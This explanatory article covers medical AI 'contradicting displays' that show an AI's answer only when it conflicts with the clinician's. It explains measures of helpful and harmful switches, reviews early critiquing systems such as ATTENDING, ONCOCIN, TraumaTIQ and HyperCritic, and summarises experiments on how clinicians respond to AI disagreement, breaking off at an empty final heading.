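# When medical AI disagrees with the clinician: how to design displays that prompt reconsideration and not deference

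## What is a contradicting display, and how is a good change of mind measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they decide what to do. Some of it now uses artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn from large numbers of past scans or records and produce their own answer, such as a diagnosis or a suspicious area on an image. The software can show its answer in every case, or it can hide the answer until the clinician has given one and then show it only if the two conflict, in an interface element called a contradicting display. This display can help a clinician catch an error before it reaches the patient, but it can also lead them to abandon a correct answer.

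In German breast screening, for example, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve screening sites where radiologists could do this reading in a viewer with built-in AI. If a radiologist using the viewer marks a set of images normal but the AI model has rated them highly suspicious, an alert opens with the suspicious region marked. The radiologist must then look again and accept or reject the suggestion. No alert appears if the radiologist has already marked the images suspicious.

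### The five steps

Other contradicting displays follow the same sequence, though the details differ a good deal.

1. The clinician records an answer. This has to happen before the AI's answer is visible, or there is nothing independent to compare. The German system met the condition only roughly. Its worklist already carried a "normal" tag on the examinations that the model rated as clearly unsuspicious, more than half of the total, so a missing tag told the radiologist a little before the reading began.
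2. The software compares the two answers. With "normal" and "suspicious" that is trivial. With diagnoses in free text it is a problem in its own right, because two doctors can word one disease differently. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, needed a separate language model just to judge whether each diagnosis in their experiment matched the reference diagnosis.
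3. A rule determines whether the conflict leads to a display. The German model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its makers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would exceed it. The rule also works in one direction only. A radiologist who suspects cancer where the model found nothing gets no alert at this point.
4. The display appears. It may hold the bare answer or, as in Germany, the place on the image where the clinician should look.
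5. The clinician keeps the first answer or changes it.

Eisemann and colleagues use a separate word for each of the later stages. An alert is "triggered" when the score passes the threshold, "shown" when the radiologist has also judged the examination normal, and "accepted" when the radiologist then changes that judgment. A percentage of accepted alerts therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a percentage of those triggered or those shown.

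In most laboratory research on this subject, participants answer, see the AI's answer whether or not it conflicts with theirs, and then answer again. The conflicting cases resemble a contradicting display closely enough to be informative. But the participants have also seen the AI agree with them many times, whereas a clinician using a pure contradicting display sees the AI's answer only when it disagrees. That could plausibly make clinicians either more wary of the AI or more irritated by it, and experiments that show the AI's answer in every case cannot determine which.

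### Switches, reliance and bias

When the clinician and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician either switches or stays, so there are four possible outcomes. After seeing the AI's answer, the clinician may change from a wrong answer to a right one (a helpful switch) or from a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful switch). The clinician may also keep an answer that was right or keep one that was wrong.

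Researchers describe the failures as over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the pair to a 1997 typology of automation use, which called them misuse and disuse. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a tired doctor may follow a system without trusting it much.

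Automation bias and anchoring are explanations of why people behave as they do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgments close to the first answer one saw or gave. With a contradicting display, automation bias can draw the clinician towards the AI's answer, while anchoring may keep their second judgment near the answer they first recorded. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give this anchoring risk as one reason for studying workflows in which people see the AI's recommendation from the start.

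A harmful switch does not prove automation bias, because the radiologist may have examined the marked region carefully and found a shadow that really does look like a tumour. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, distinguishes two kinds of reliance by how the clinician handles a disagreement with the AI. In calibrated reliance, the clinician treats the output as one item of evidence and checks any disagreement, while in uncalibrated reliance the clinician settles it by deferring. Sánchez presents these as ends of a continuum, not as observed types of doctor. A contradicting display is supposed to prompt reconsideration but may prompt deference instead. The two can be hard to tell apart in a single case, since both can end with the clinician adopting the AI's answer.

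### Why acceptance rates mislead

Counting how often clinicians accept the AI's answer is an obvious but flawed measure, as an invented example shows. In it, a clinician and an AI each judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 140, only the AI is right in 30, only the clinician is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. When both are wrong, they have given the same answer, because there are only two possible answers. A contradicting display therefore appears only in the 50 cases where one is right and the other is wrong.

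The AI is right in 30 of the conflicts and wrong in 20. A clinician who never switches gets 160 answers right, and one who always defers gets 170, because this AI is somewhat more accurate than the clinician. Switching in half of the conflicts of each kind gives 165. Switching in 24 of the 30 conflicts where the AI is right, and in only 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, gives 180.

| What the clinician does | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Final answers that match the AI's | Right answers |
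|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 150 (75%) | 160 |
| Switches in half of each | 15 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 175 (87.5%) | 165 |
| Always defers | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 200 (100%) | 170 |
| Switches selectively | 24 of 30 | 4 of 20 | 178 (89%) | 180 |

The clinician who switches in half of each type of case and the selective clinician differ by only 1.5 percentage points in their agreement with the AI, but their results differ by 15 cases out of 200. Agreement is high for everybody because the clinician and the AI agreed in 150 cases before any display appeared. Even a clinician who never saw the display would agree with the AI 75% of the time.

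Excluding cases of initial agreement improves the measure, but not enough. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overrate their own competence, lists both the agreement fraction, which covers all decisions, and the switch fraction, which counts switches only among cases of initial disagreement. The selective clinician switched in 28 of 50 conflicts, a switch fraction of 56%. But a clinician could reach the same fraction with 8 helpful and 20 harmful switches, ending with 148 correct answers, which is worse than without the display. With 28 helpful switches and no harmful ones, the fraction would again be 56%, but the clinician would end with 188 correct answers, which is close to perfect.

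A hospital's override rate, the share of alerts after which clinicians keep their original plan, is also hard to interpret. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero may mean clinicians accept alerts uncritically, but it may also mean that the model is accurate, the cases were easy or the workflow left no room to object. A high rate may reflect vigilance or alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many wrong or unimportant alerts. In the German study, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts shown, a little under half, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they accepted the right ones.

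A more careful approach is to measure separately how often people followed right advice and wrong advice. Many studies have done this without recording a first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this measure does not distinguish a person who weighed the advice from one who would have given that answer anyway. In the 200 cases, the clinician who never switches does not rely on the AI at all. But this clinician gives the same answer as the AI in 140 of the 170 cases where the AI is right, and so seems to follow right advice 82% of the time. The clinician also shares the AI's error in 10 of the 30 cases where it is wrong, so an analyst would report over-reliance in a third of those cases.

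### The two rates

Schemmer and colleagues propose recording the clinician's first answer, discarding every case in which it already matched the AI's, and computing two shares from the rest. They first proposed this two-part measure a year earlier, in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). The corrected share, which they call relative AI reliance, is the number of helpful switches divided by the number of cases in which the clinician was at first wrong and the AI was right. The held share, which they call relative self-reliance, is the number of right answers kept divided by the number of cases in which the clinician was at first right and the AI was wrong. Each runs from 0 to 1, and neither is much use alone, because a clinician who always defers to the AI scores 1 on the corrected share and 0 on the held share, while one who never listens to it scores the reverse.

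For the 200 cases, writing *c* for the corrected share and *h* for the held share,

right answers = 140 + 30*c* + 20*h*.

The selective clinician has *c* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.8, which gives 140 + 24 + 16 = 180. If a clinician instead switches at a fixed rate *p* in every conflict, regardless of the case, then *c* = *p* and *h* = 1 − *p*, and the total is 160 + 10*p*. That total rises from 160 to at most 170 as the clinician switches more often. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a new display can raise accuracy simply because people follow the AI more often, and that if a study reports only accuracy, this gain will look like better judgment.

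Reconsideration therefore differs from deference in the gap between how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they switch when it is wrong. That gap is 60 percentage points for the selective clinician (80% minus 20%) and zero for anyone who switches equally often in both cases.

The gap can change how one reads a published result, as it does for the study that introduced the measure. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then showed them an AI's verdict. Without explanations, participants had a corrected share of about 30% and a held share of about 72%. They therefore switched in about 30% of the cases where the AI was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong. On these averages, they were reluctant to switch and barely told good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high held share as a sign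 that people could recognise wrong advice. When the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, the gap widened from about 2 points to about 8, which is still small.

Schemmer and colleagues consider the two shares high enough when the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In the example, that means more than 170 right answers. The selective clinician meets this standard. The clinician who switches in half the cases of each kind does not, although the display brings a gain of 5 right answers over working alone. With a corrected share of one half, the held share would have to exceed three quarters to meet the standard. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a perfect score on both shares is out of reach, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

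### Where the rates need care

A deeper objection is that the rates rely on hindsight. If a clinician follows advice that was very likely right given everything visible at the time, but it turns out to be wrong, the rates still count a harmful switch. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes measuring separately how likely a person is to follow the AI and how well that person tells the cases apart, and judging the losses against what a rational decision-maker could have achieved in the same task. This seems right as a correction to how we interpret individual switches. Over many cases, though, the two rates still show whether clinicians switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and they don't require a model of an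 ideal clinician, which would be hard to build for real patients.

Counting right answers also treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are in medicine. In cancer screening, a clinician who switches may catch a tumour or may call a healthy woman back for tests she did not need. Anyone comparing two displays would want to weight the helpful and harmful switches before adding them up, and people will disagree about the weights.

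Correction and misleading rates are easy to misread because their denominators vary. Huang and colleagues report that specialists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their errors, but this rate counts all initially wrong diagnoses, including those where the AI was wrong too. Their misleading rate likewise counts all initially right diagnoses. Calculated this way, the selective clinician in the 200 cases would have a correction rate of 24 in 40, or 60%, compared with 80% when only cases with correct AI advice are counted. The misleading rate would be 4 in 160, or 2.5%, compared with 20% when only cases with wrong AI advice are counted. Both versions are legitimate, but the 2.5% measures how often the AI spoils a right answer overall, while the 20% measures how well a clinician resists wrong advice when it comes. In open-ended diagnosis,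 the clinician and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong. A contradicting display would appear in such a case, but neither the corrected share nor the held share would include it.

Conflicts are a minority of cases, and those in which the AI is wrong are rarer still if the AI is good, so the rate of harmful switches is hard to estimate. With 4 harmful switches in 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from roughly 6% to 44%. Experimenters get more of these conflicts by including more AI errors. The AI in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose each participant's sixteen reviews so that it was wrong in half of them. No hospital would tolerate that error rate for long, and people who see an error every other time may behave differently from people who see one a month.

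*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them used novices, so the values measured so far may not apply to clinicians, although the definitions do. The review also found that researchers still disagree about which measures to use.

The corrected share is usually hard to compute for real patients because researchers must know the right answer in every conflict, including those in which the clinician rejected the alert and ordered no further test. Eisemann and colleagues could see the outcomes for women whose radiologists accepted an alert. For the rejected alerts, they could not yet tell whether the radiologists had avoided needless recalls or missed cancers, and they expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

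## Where did software that criticises a clinician's plan come from, and did it work?

Software that criticises a clinician's plan predates today's AI models. In the early 1980s, some builders of medical expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, began having the doctor enter a plan first. The program then commented on the plan's faults instead of opening with its own answer. Such programs are called critiquing systems.

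### Why expert answers were not enough

Some earlier programs gave good advice, but doctors still didn't adopt them. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, describes a test of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for meningitis. Eight infectious-disease specialists found its treatments acceptable in 65% of cases, compared with 43% to 63% for those of their colleagues on the panel. Van der Lei repeats Miller and Masarie's explanation for the poor uptake. They argued that developers had built a "Greek oracle", which took all the facts from the doctor and gave back a verdict without using the doctor's own intelligence.

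If specialists reject a third to a half of one another's treatments, as they did in the MYCIN evaluation, a program that matches one good doctor will contradict many others.

Perry Miller (not the Miller of the oracle argument) had this variation in mind when he built ATTENDING, which commented on anaesthesia plans. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), a dissertation proposal that reviews the early systems, describes it as the first program to be called a critiquing system. ATTENDING stored the choices involved in an anaesthetic as a network of decisions and sub-decisions, linked to the risks of particular medical problems. It checked the anaesthetist's plan against this network and wrote a few paragraphs that discussed the risks, suggested alternatives and confirmed which choices were acceptable. Miller worried that a program that simply announced the right answer would lead some doctors to follow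 it without thinking, and would annoy others until they stopped using it. Researchers now try to measure similar problems, which they call over-reliance and under-reliance.

ONCOCIN began as a program that advised doctors on cancer chemotherapy. Its users objected to having to justify every override, and in 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe described a version that critiqued the doctor's own plan. The program still worked out its own treatment from the written protocol but, like a modern clinician-first display, did not show it until the doctor had entered a plan. It then compared the two step by step, listed the significant differences and let the doctor ask for an explanation of any of them.

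ONCOCIN also had a weakness that modern displays can share. Its explanations were its own rules translated into English, so they could show how the program had reached its treatment plan but, as Gertner points out, not what was wrong with the doctor's.

### The case for commenting

Gertner's proposal for TraumaTIQ, a critic for emergency teams treating gunshot and stab wounds, gives the fullest argument for the approach. Doctors tend to reject software that they find intrusive, slow or a challenge to their judgment. A critic leaves the main decision with them. They have to attend to it only when it detects a significant problem, whereas they have to read a recommended plan every time and work out how it differs from their own. A critic can also allow for several acceptable plans, which matters because training, experience and equipment vary and there is seldom one correct way to treat a patient.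 Gertner adds that a program which only recommends is no help once the doctor has decided to do something else, which is when advice might be most useful.

Most of this concerns whether doctors will tolerate the software, with little about whether they will make better decisions. A doctor can keep formal control and still defer to every comment. Staying silent about small differences saves the doctor's attention only if the program can tell them from serious ones. A doctor used to getting comments may also start to read silence as approval, even in cases the program's rules do not cover.

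### How TraumaTIQ worked

TraumaTIQ, which commented on orders, was added to TraumAID, an expert system that built its own treatment plan from the findings, test results and orders a nurse typed in during the emergency. Some time usually passes between an order and the procedure, while staff fetch equipment or move the patient, and a comment that arrives in this gap can still stop a mistake. Timing also matters in software for designers. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes a study in which people who had to ask the software for criticism often waited until they thought they had finished, when problems were impractical to fix.

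The nurse recorded what the doctor ordered but not why, so TraumaTIQ first had to infer the doctor's plan. If an order also appeared in TraumAID's plan, the program assigned it the same goal as in that plan. If not, it searched for another current goal that the order could serve, and then for one connected with an investigation already under way. If it found none, it usually left the reason blank. These rules gave the doctor the benefit of the doubt because Gertner assumed that the head of a trauma team was more likely to pursue the right goal poorly than to pursue the wrong one.

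The program then checked the inferred plan for four kinds of fault: a goal that the doctor had neglected, an action that served no relevant goal, a poor choice of procedure, and actions in the wrong order. It waited before reporting a neglected goal, because the doctor might not have got to it yet. The rule of thumb was to wait for about a tenth of the time that the goal could safely be delayed, so a goal that could safely wait an hour would produce a comment after about six minutes.

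The next step was to filter errors by significance. Gertner planned for the software to ignore harmless errors, issue a reminder for those that might do harm, and issue a warning for those that might kill. It would normally ignore an unnecessary course of antibiotics but comment on an unnecessary peritoneal lavage, an invasive test for bleeding in the abdomen, because the test takes time and carries risk.

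The program turned whatever passed the filter into a sentence. At the proposal stage, it did this by inserting the names of goals and actions into templates, which could produce advice such as "Please consider performing a close chest wound".

One of Gertner's examples shows why the inference mattered. A patient has a gunshot wound in the abdomen and no feeling in either leg, so the team must check for a fracture of the lower spine. An X-ray and a CT scan would both show one, but the X-ray is quicker, so TraumaTIQ suggests it if the doctor orders the CT scan. If the patient also has blood in the urine, the team must check for kidney damage too. The CT scan is the only test TraumAID has for that, and it also covers the spine. The CT order is now correct, and a doctor who orders only the X-ray gets two comments, one about the kidney and one about the spine. A rule that checked each order separately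 would miss that the right test for the spine depends on what else the team must check.

### Can software tell what the doctor intended?

TraumaTIQ received orders as the doctor gave them, but Van der Lei's program, HyperCritic, relied entirely on the electronic notes of Dutch general practitioners (GPs) treating high blood pressure. It worked out from the notes what the GP had done at each visit, such as starting a drug or changing a dose. It then checked whether the patient's condition ruled the action out, whether the GP had done the necessary tests beforehand, whether monitoring was up to date, and whether a side effect had appeared.

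Before testing the program, van der Lei and two colleagues tested whether a human expert could criticise treatment from the same material. An internist read the records of five patients and made 48 comments on their treatment. The GP who had treated them judged 25 relevant, 11 partly relevant and 12 irrelevant. His most frequent objection, raised ten times, was that the internist had misunderstood what he was trying to do. In one case the internist criticised blood tests as superfluous. The GP had ordered them to reassure the patient, who had asked for them because a relative of hers with high blood pressure had recently died of a rare disease.

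Three other GPs also judged the 48 comments and did not notice these misunderstandings. Evaluations that rely on outside experts can miss such errors because a comment can look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the patient. The three GPs also often disagreed with each other. They broadly accepted 12 of the 17 comments about carrying out a treatment, such as doses and precautions, but only 3 of the 18 about diagnosis.

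Van der Lei knew the record had gaps, so HyperCritic never called a test inappropriate merely because the record gave no reason for it. It did comment when an indicated test was missing.

### Agreement with experts

Treatment plans often have no single right answer, so researchers usually can't count helpful and harmful switches. Van der Lei and Gertner each compared their program's comments with those of experts instead.

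To evaluate HyperCritic, eight physicians reviewed 20 patient records covering 243 visits, then judged one another's comments and the program's. In total, 260 comments were accepted by at least six of the eight, and HyperCritic had produced 118 of these (45%). Many of the others concerned subjects it did not cover or depended on free text it could not interpret. HyperCritic's own comments were mostly sound. At least six physicians accepted 118 of its 169 comments, and three or fewer accepted only 10 (6%). The physicians' own comments did worse, with 89 of 437 (20%) accepted by three or fewer.

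Van der Lei and colleagues also scored each reviewer, human and computer, against the majority opinion, and HyperCritic scored higher than all eight physicians. The comparison was somewhat biased in the program's favour, because it left out the comments that HyperCritic was not built to make and counted HyperCritic's own vote in the majority. Still, a critic that misses half of what experts would mention but is seldom wrong when it comments may be preferable. Van der Lei wanted it that way because unwarranted comments antagonise doctors who never asked for advice.

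The results for TraumaTIQ in the finished dissertation, also called *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1996), look similar. Three trauma experts commented on the care that 97 real patients had received. TraumaTIQ produced 48.3% of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.3% of those that two or more had made. It did better on the faults that experts agreed about, which is some evidence that it picked out the ones that mattered. However, these are percentages of the experts' comments, so a program could raise them by commenting on everything.

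### Did people decide better?

Before a transfusion, blood bank technologists may have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. This task has a right answer, so it allowed a cleaner test of critiquing software. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared a group of medical technologists who used a critiquing system with a group without decision support. The program checked for four kinds of error and commented on intermediate conclusions as well as final ones, so a technologist could correct a mistake before basing later conclusions on it.

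The group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four test cases (p < 0.000005). Guerlain and colleagues reported in 1999 that the critic eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four. Results showed only a trend towards improvement on a case where the program's knowledge was incomplete, presumably the fourth.

The incomplete case matters most for contradicting displays, because every AI model will handle some cases badly. The technologists did not appear to do worse on it, which is mildly encouraging. But this was only one case, and a program with a gap in its knowledge is less dangerous than one that confidently objects to a right answer. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that criticism can lead people to switch to right answers than that it won't lead them to switch to wrong ones.

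A comparison with unaided work also cannot show that critiquing is better than other ways of using the same knowledge. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, listed as 2020 but probably from the 1990s) reports a separate pilot study that addresses this. "Brittleness" is the tendency of expert systems to fail on kinds of case that their builders did not foresee. In the pilot, 32 certified technologists each used one of two designs. One completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologists' work as they did the analysis themselves. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first design than with the second. This is the most direct evidence from the period that people do better when the computer checks their work than when it does the work for them, although neither design began by giving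 a complete answer, as an oracle would.

### What later systems kept

The German breast-screening viewer keeps two of the old rules: the clinician judges first, and the software gives no feedback below a threshold. AI Consult, a modern tool for primary-care clinics, sorts its feedback by seriousness, much as Gertner sorted errors into three grades.

Software that criticises clinicians' plans now rarely tries to infer their reasons. Gertner complained that the reminder and alert systems of her day went off whether or not the doctor had already shown that they intended to deal with the problem, and drug-safety alerts often have the same fault. Inferring intentions matters less for an image model that compares two labels, because "normal" and "suspicious" conflict whatever the radiologist was thinking. It still matters for treatment plans, as the misunderstood blood tests show.

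Modern displays have also moved towards what Gertner called differential critiquing, which compares the user's answer with the program's. The alternative, analytical critiquing, checks the user's answer against stated requirements, so it can identify any requirement the answer fails to meet. HyperCritic, for example, could warn that a drug was unsuitable because the patient's kidneys were failing. A model that has learned from examples may be far more accurate than HyperCritic's rules but unable to give such a reason.

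The evaluations of these early critics left two of the main claims in their favour untested. ONCOCIN's developers changed their design in response to complaints, but that does not show that doctors preferred the new one. Gertner's proposal planned only an informal comparison of doctors' reactions to recommendations and critiques. The expert comparisons of HyperCritic and TraumaTIQ covered comments on care that patients had already received, so they could not show whether the treating doctors would have changed course, or whether patients would have benefited if they had. Van der Lei cites a warning from Clement McDonald, who had studied computer reminders in working clinics, that such review had changed care significantly only where the doctors had agreed beforehand on the ideal approach.

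## How do clinicians respond when an AI contradicts them?

Newer experiments show clinicians an AI's answer while they are still deciding, so researchers can test whether clinicians change their minds. Most evaluations of the early critics could not test this. On average, clinicians keep their first answer in most disagreements, even when the AI is right. They also abandon correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicts them, in roughly a sixth of such cases in a large pooled analysis and in more than half in another experiment.

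These experiments follow two designs. In clinician-first experiments, participants answer before they see the AI's answer, so researchers can count how often they change theirs. In AI-first experiments, the AI's answer is available from the start, and researchers compare performance with accurate advice, flawed advice or none. That comparison measures the advice's average effect on answers, but not whether anyone changed their mind. The order itself also affects how clinicians respond. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate MRI, clinicians followed the AI more when they saw its decisions in advance.

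### Clinicians who answered first

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini's *Calibrating Reliance* pooled six experiments in which a total of 314 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the five experiments for which the paper reports its accuracy. It contradicted participants in 27% of cases. Participants switched to its answer in 28% of these conflicts and otherwise kept their own.

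The researchers report harmful switches ("misuse") and failures to accept right advice ("disuse") as natural logarithms of odds ratios, not as simple rates. The misuse ratio divides the odds of a harmful switch by the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. Its pooled logarithm is −1.5, and the negative value means that clinicians kept their right answers more often than they gave them up. The disuse ratio divides the odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice by the odds of a helpful switch. Its pooled logarithm is 0.7, so clinicians were about twice as likely to keep an error as to correct it.

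The last two columns below convert each experiment's figures into approximate rates. Each pattern is a small part of all decisions, so the ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the counts. For misuse, that ratio is *e*^−1.5, or about 0.22 harmful switches for every right answer kept, so the harmful switch rate is 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%.

| Task | Switched in conflicts | Switched when the AI was right (approx.) | Switched when the AI was wrong (approx.) |
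|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (12 radiologists) | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| Spinal X-rays (7 orthopaedic specialists) | 44% | 79% | 12% |
| Heart tracings (21 clinicians) | 32% | 45% | 18% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 26% | 33% | 15% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 27% | 31% | 23% |
| Pooled | 28% | 33% | 18% |

On the pooled figures, clinicians switched in 33% of conflicts when the AI was right and 18% when it was wrong. That gap of 15 percentage points is wider than the gaps in the hotel-review experiment, but it still leaves two-thirds of correctable errors in place. (The paper's text gives slightly different pooled values from its table, and these would widen the gap to about 23 points.)

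Responses varied widely around the average. The knee radiologists rarely changed their answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad, whereas the spinal specialists corrected most of their errors and resisted most of the wrong advice. But only seven spinal specialists took part, and each judged twelve images.

Participants' accuracy rose by a pooled 3.5 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 2. It rose even for the spinal X-rays and ulcerative colitis, where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. Following the AI indiscriminately in those cases would have made participants less accurate, so they must either have recognised some of the bad advice or benefited from a second look.

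Cabitza and colleagues also combine the patterns into one score, which they call appropriate reliance. It is the share of all decisions, including those in which the AI agreed with the clinician, that count as successes. A decision counts if the clinician made a helpful switch, kept a right answer against wrong advice, or reached the right answer after both clinician and AI had been wrong. If both were right, the decision counts only if the clinician became more confident, and if both were wrong and the clinician stayed wrong, it counts only if the clinician became less confident. The pooled score was 0.28, which the researchers class as "poor".

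The switching rates are a better guide than the score of 0.28 to how clinicians respond to contradiction. The AI contradicted participants in only 27% of cases, so even a clinician who handled every contradiction perfectly would need to earn most of the possible score by adjusting their confidence when the AI agreed with them. Someone who is certain of a right answer and stays certain gets no credit. The score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians handled the advice badly 72% of the time.

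*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or showing fluid without acute infection. They then classified the same photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

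Participants gave up right answers at a slightly higher rate than they corrected wrong ones when the AI contradicted them. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, participants corrected 784 of 1,530 errors (51%). When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, they changed 174 of 322 right answers to wrong ones (54%). Their accuracy still improved overall because the AI was right on six times as many photographs as it was wrong.

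Some of these changes had nothing to do with the AI. Participants also changed 9% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI agreed with them, perhaps because they were judging the photographs again without remembering their first answers. The three photographs that the AI got wrong were also harder. Without help, participants were right 41% of the time on these and 67% of the time on the others. The published counts are also inconsistent with the paper's other figures, because they imply an accuracy of 70% with the AI instead of 75%. The whole shortfall is in photographs where the AI was right, so the true corrected share could be as high as two-thirds. The held share is consistent with the other figures.

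The AI was right at least four times in five in both the pooled experiments and the Swedish study, yet the rate of harmful switches was about 18% in the former and 54% in the latter. One plausible explanation is the delay between the first answer and the second. Participants in the pooled experiments recorded a diagnosis and then reviewed the AI's recommendation for that case. The Swedish participants judged all 21 photographs, then went through them again with the AI's probabilities already displayed, so their second pass was close to an AI-first reading. If the delay is the reason, recording a first answer does little to prevent harmful switches when the clinician no longer remembers it.

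Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested how an inaccurate AI affects diagnosis. They asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, then showed them a heat map and a verdict from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the model was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. They seem to have noticed that the model was unreliable, because their average trust in it fell by 0.7 over the study, on a scale of 0 to 5.

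### When the AI's answer was there from the start

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in the brain. Each participant reviewed the same 50 head CT cases in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The annotations reduced under-reliance but did not eliminate it.

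This result is in the same direction as the pooled analysis, although the study design was different. A participant who missed a bleed in the session without AI but found it in one with AI may have changed their mind because of the prediction, or may have read the scan better on another day.

Concern about over-reliance is based partly on a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

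Physicians with accurate advice available scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice available scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was accurate 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed-advice group scored about 28 points lower for reasoning on the other three, twice the adjusted average difference.

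NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. The physicians were free to ignore it and had been taught to question it, but wrong advice still did harm. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that flawed advice is worse than accurate advice, but not that physicians would have done better alone.

Mammography studies have long found similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestions they were given were wrong. Sánchez classes results from simulated readings like this one as signals that need confirmation, because they do not establish how large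 the effect would be in practice.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians might learn from experience where an AI goes wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. The AI's output conflicted with what happened to the patients, and the physicians did not record their own judgment before seeing that output.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

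In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

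The labels may have limited the evidence that could correct them. A physician who seldom treats patients in the less sensitive group sees few of them recover after treatment, so has little reason to doubt the label. In the first experiment, the physicians who treated more of these patients also rated the drug higher for them, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Vinas and colleagues raise the possibility that deferring to the AI was sensible, since doctors train to work within established classifications, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the AI was experimental. That could justify the treatment decisions, but it is harder to justify the effectiveness ratings this way, because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by then. The effect may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had earlier found it in internet users, in an experiment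 that did not attribute the labels to an AI.

### Which failure costs more?

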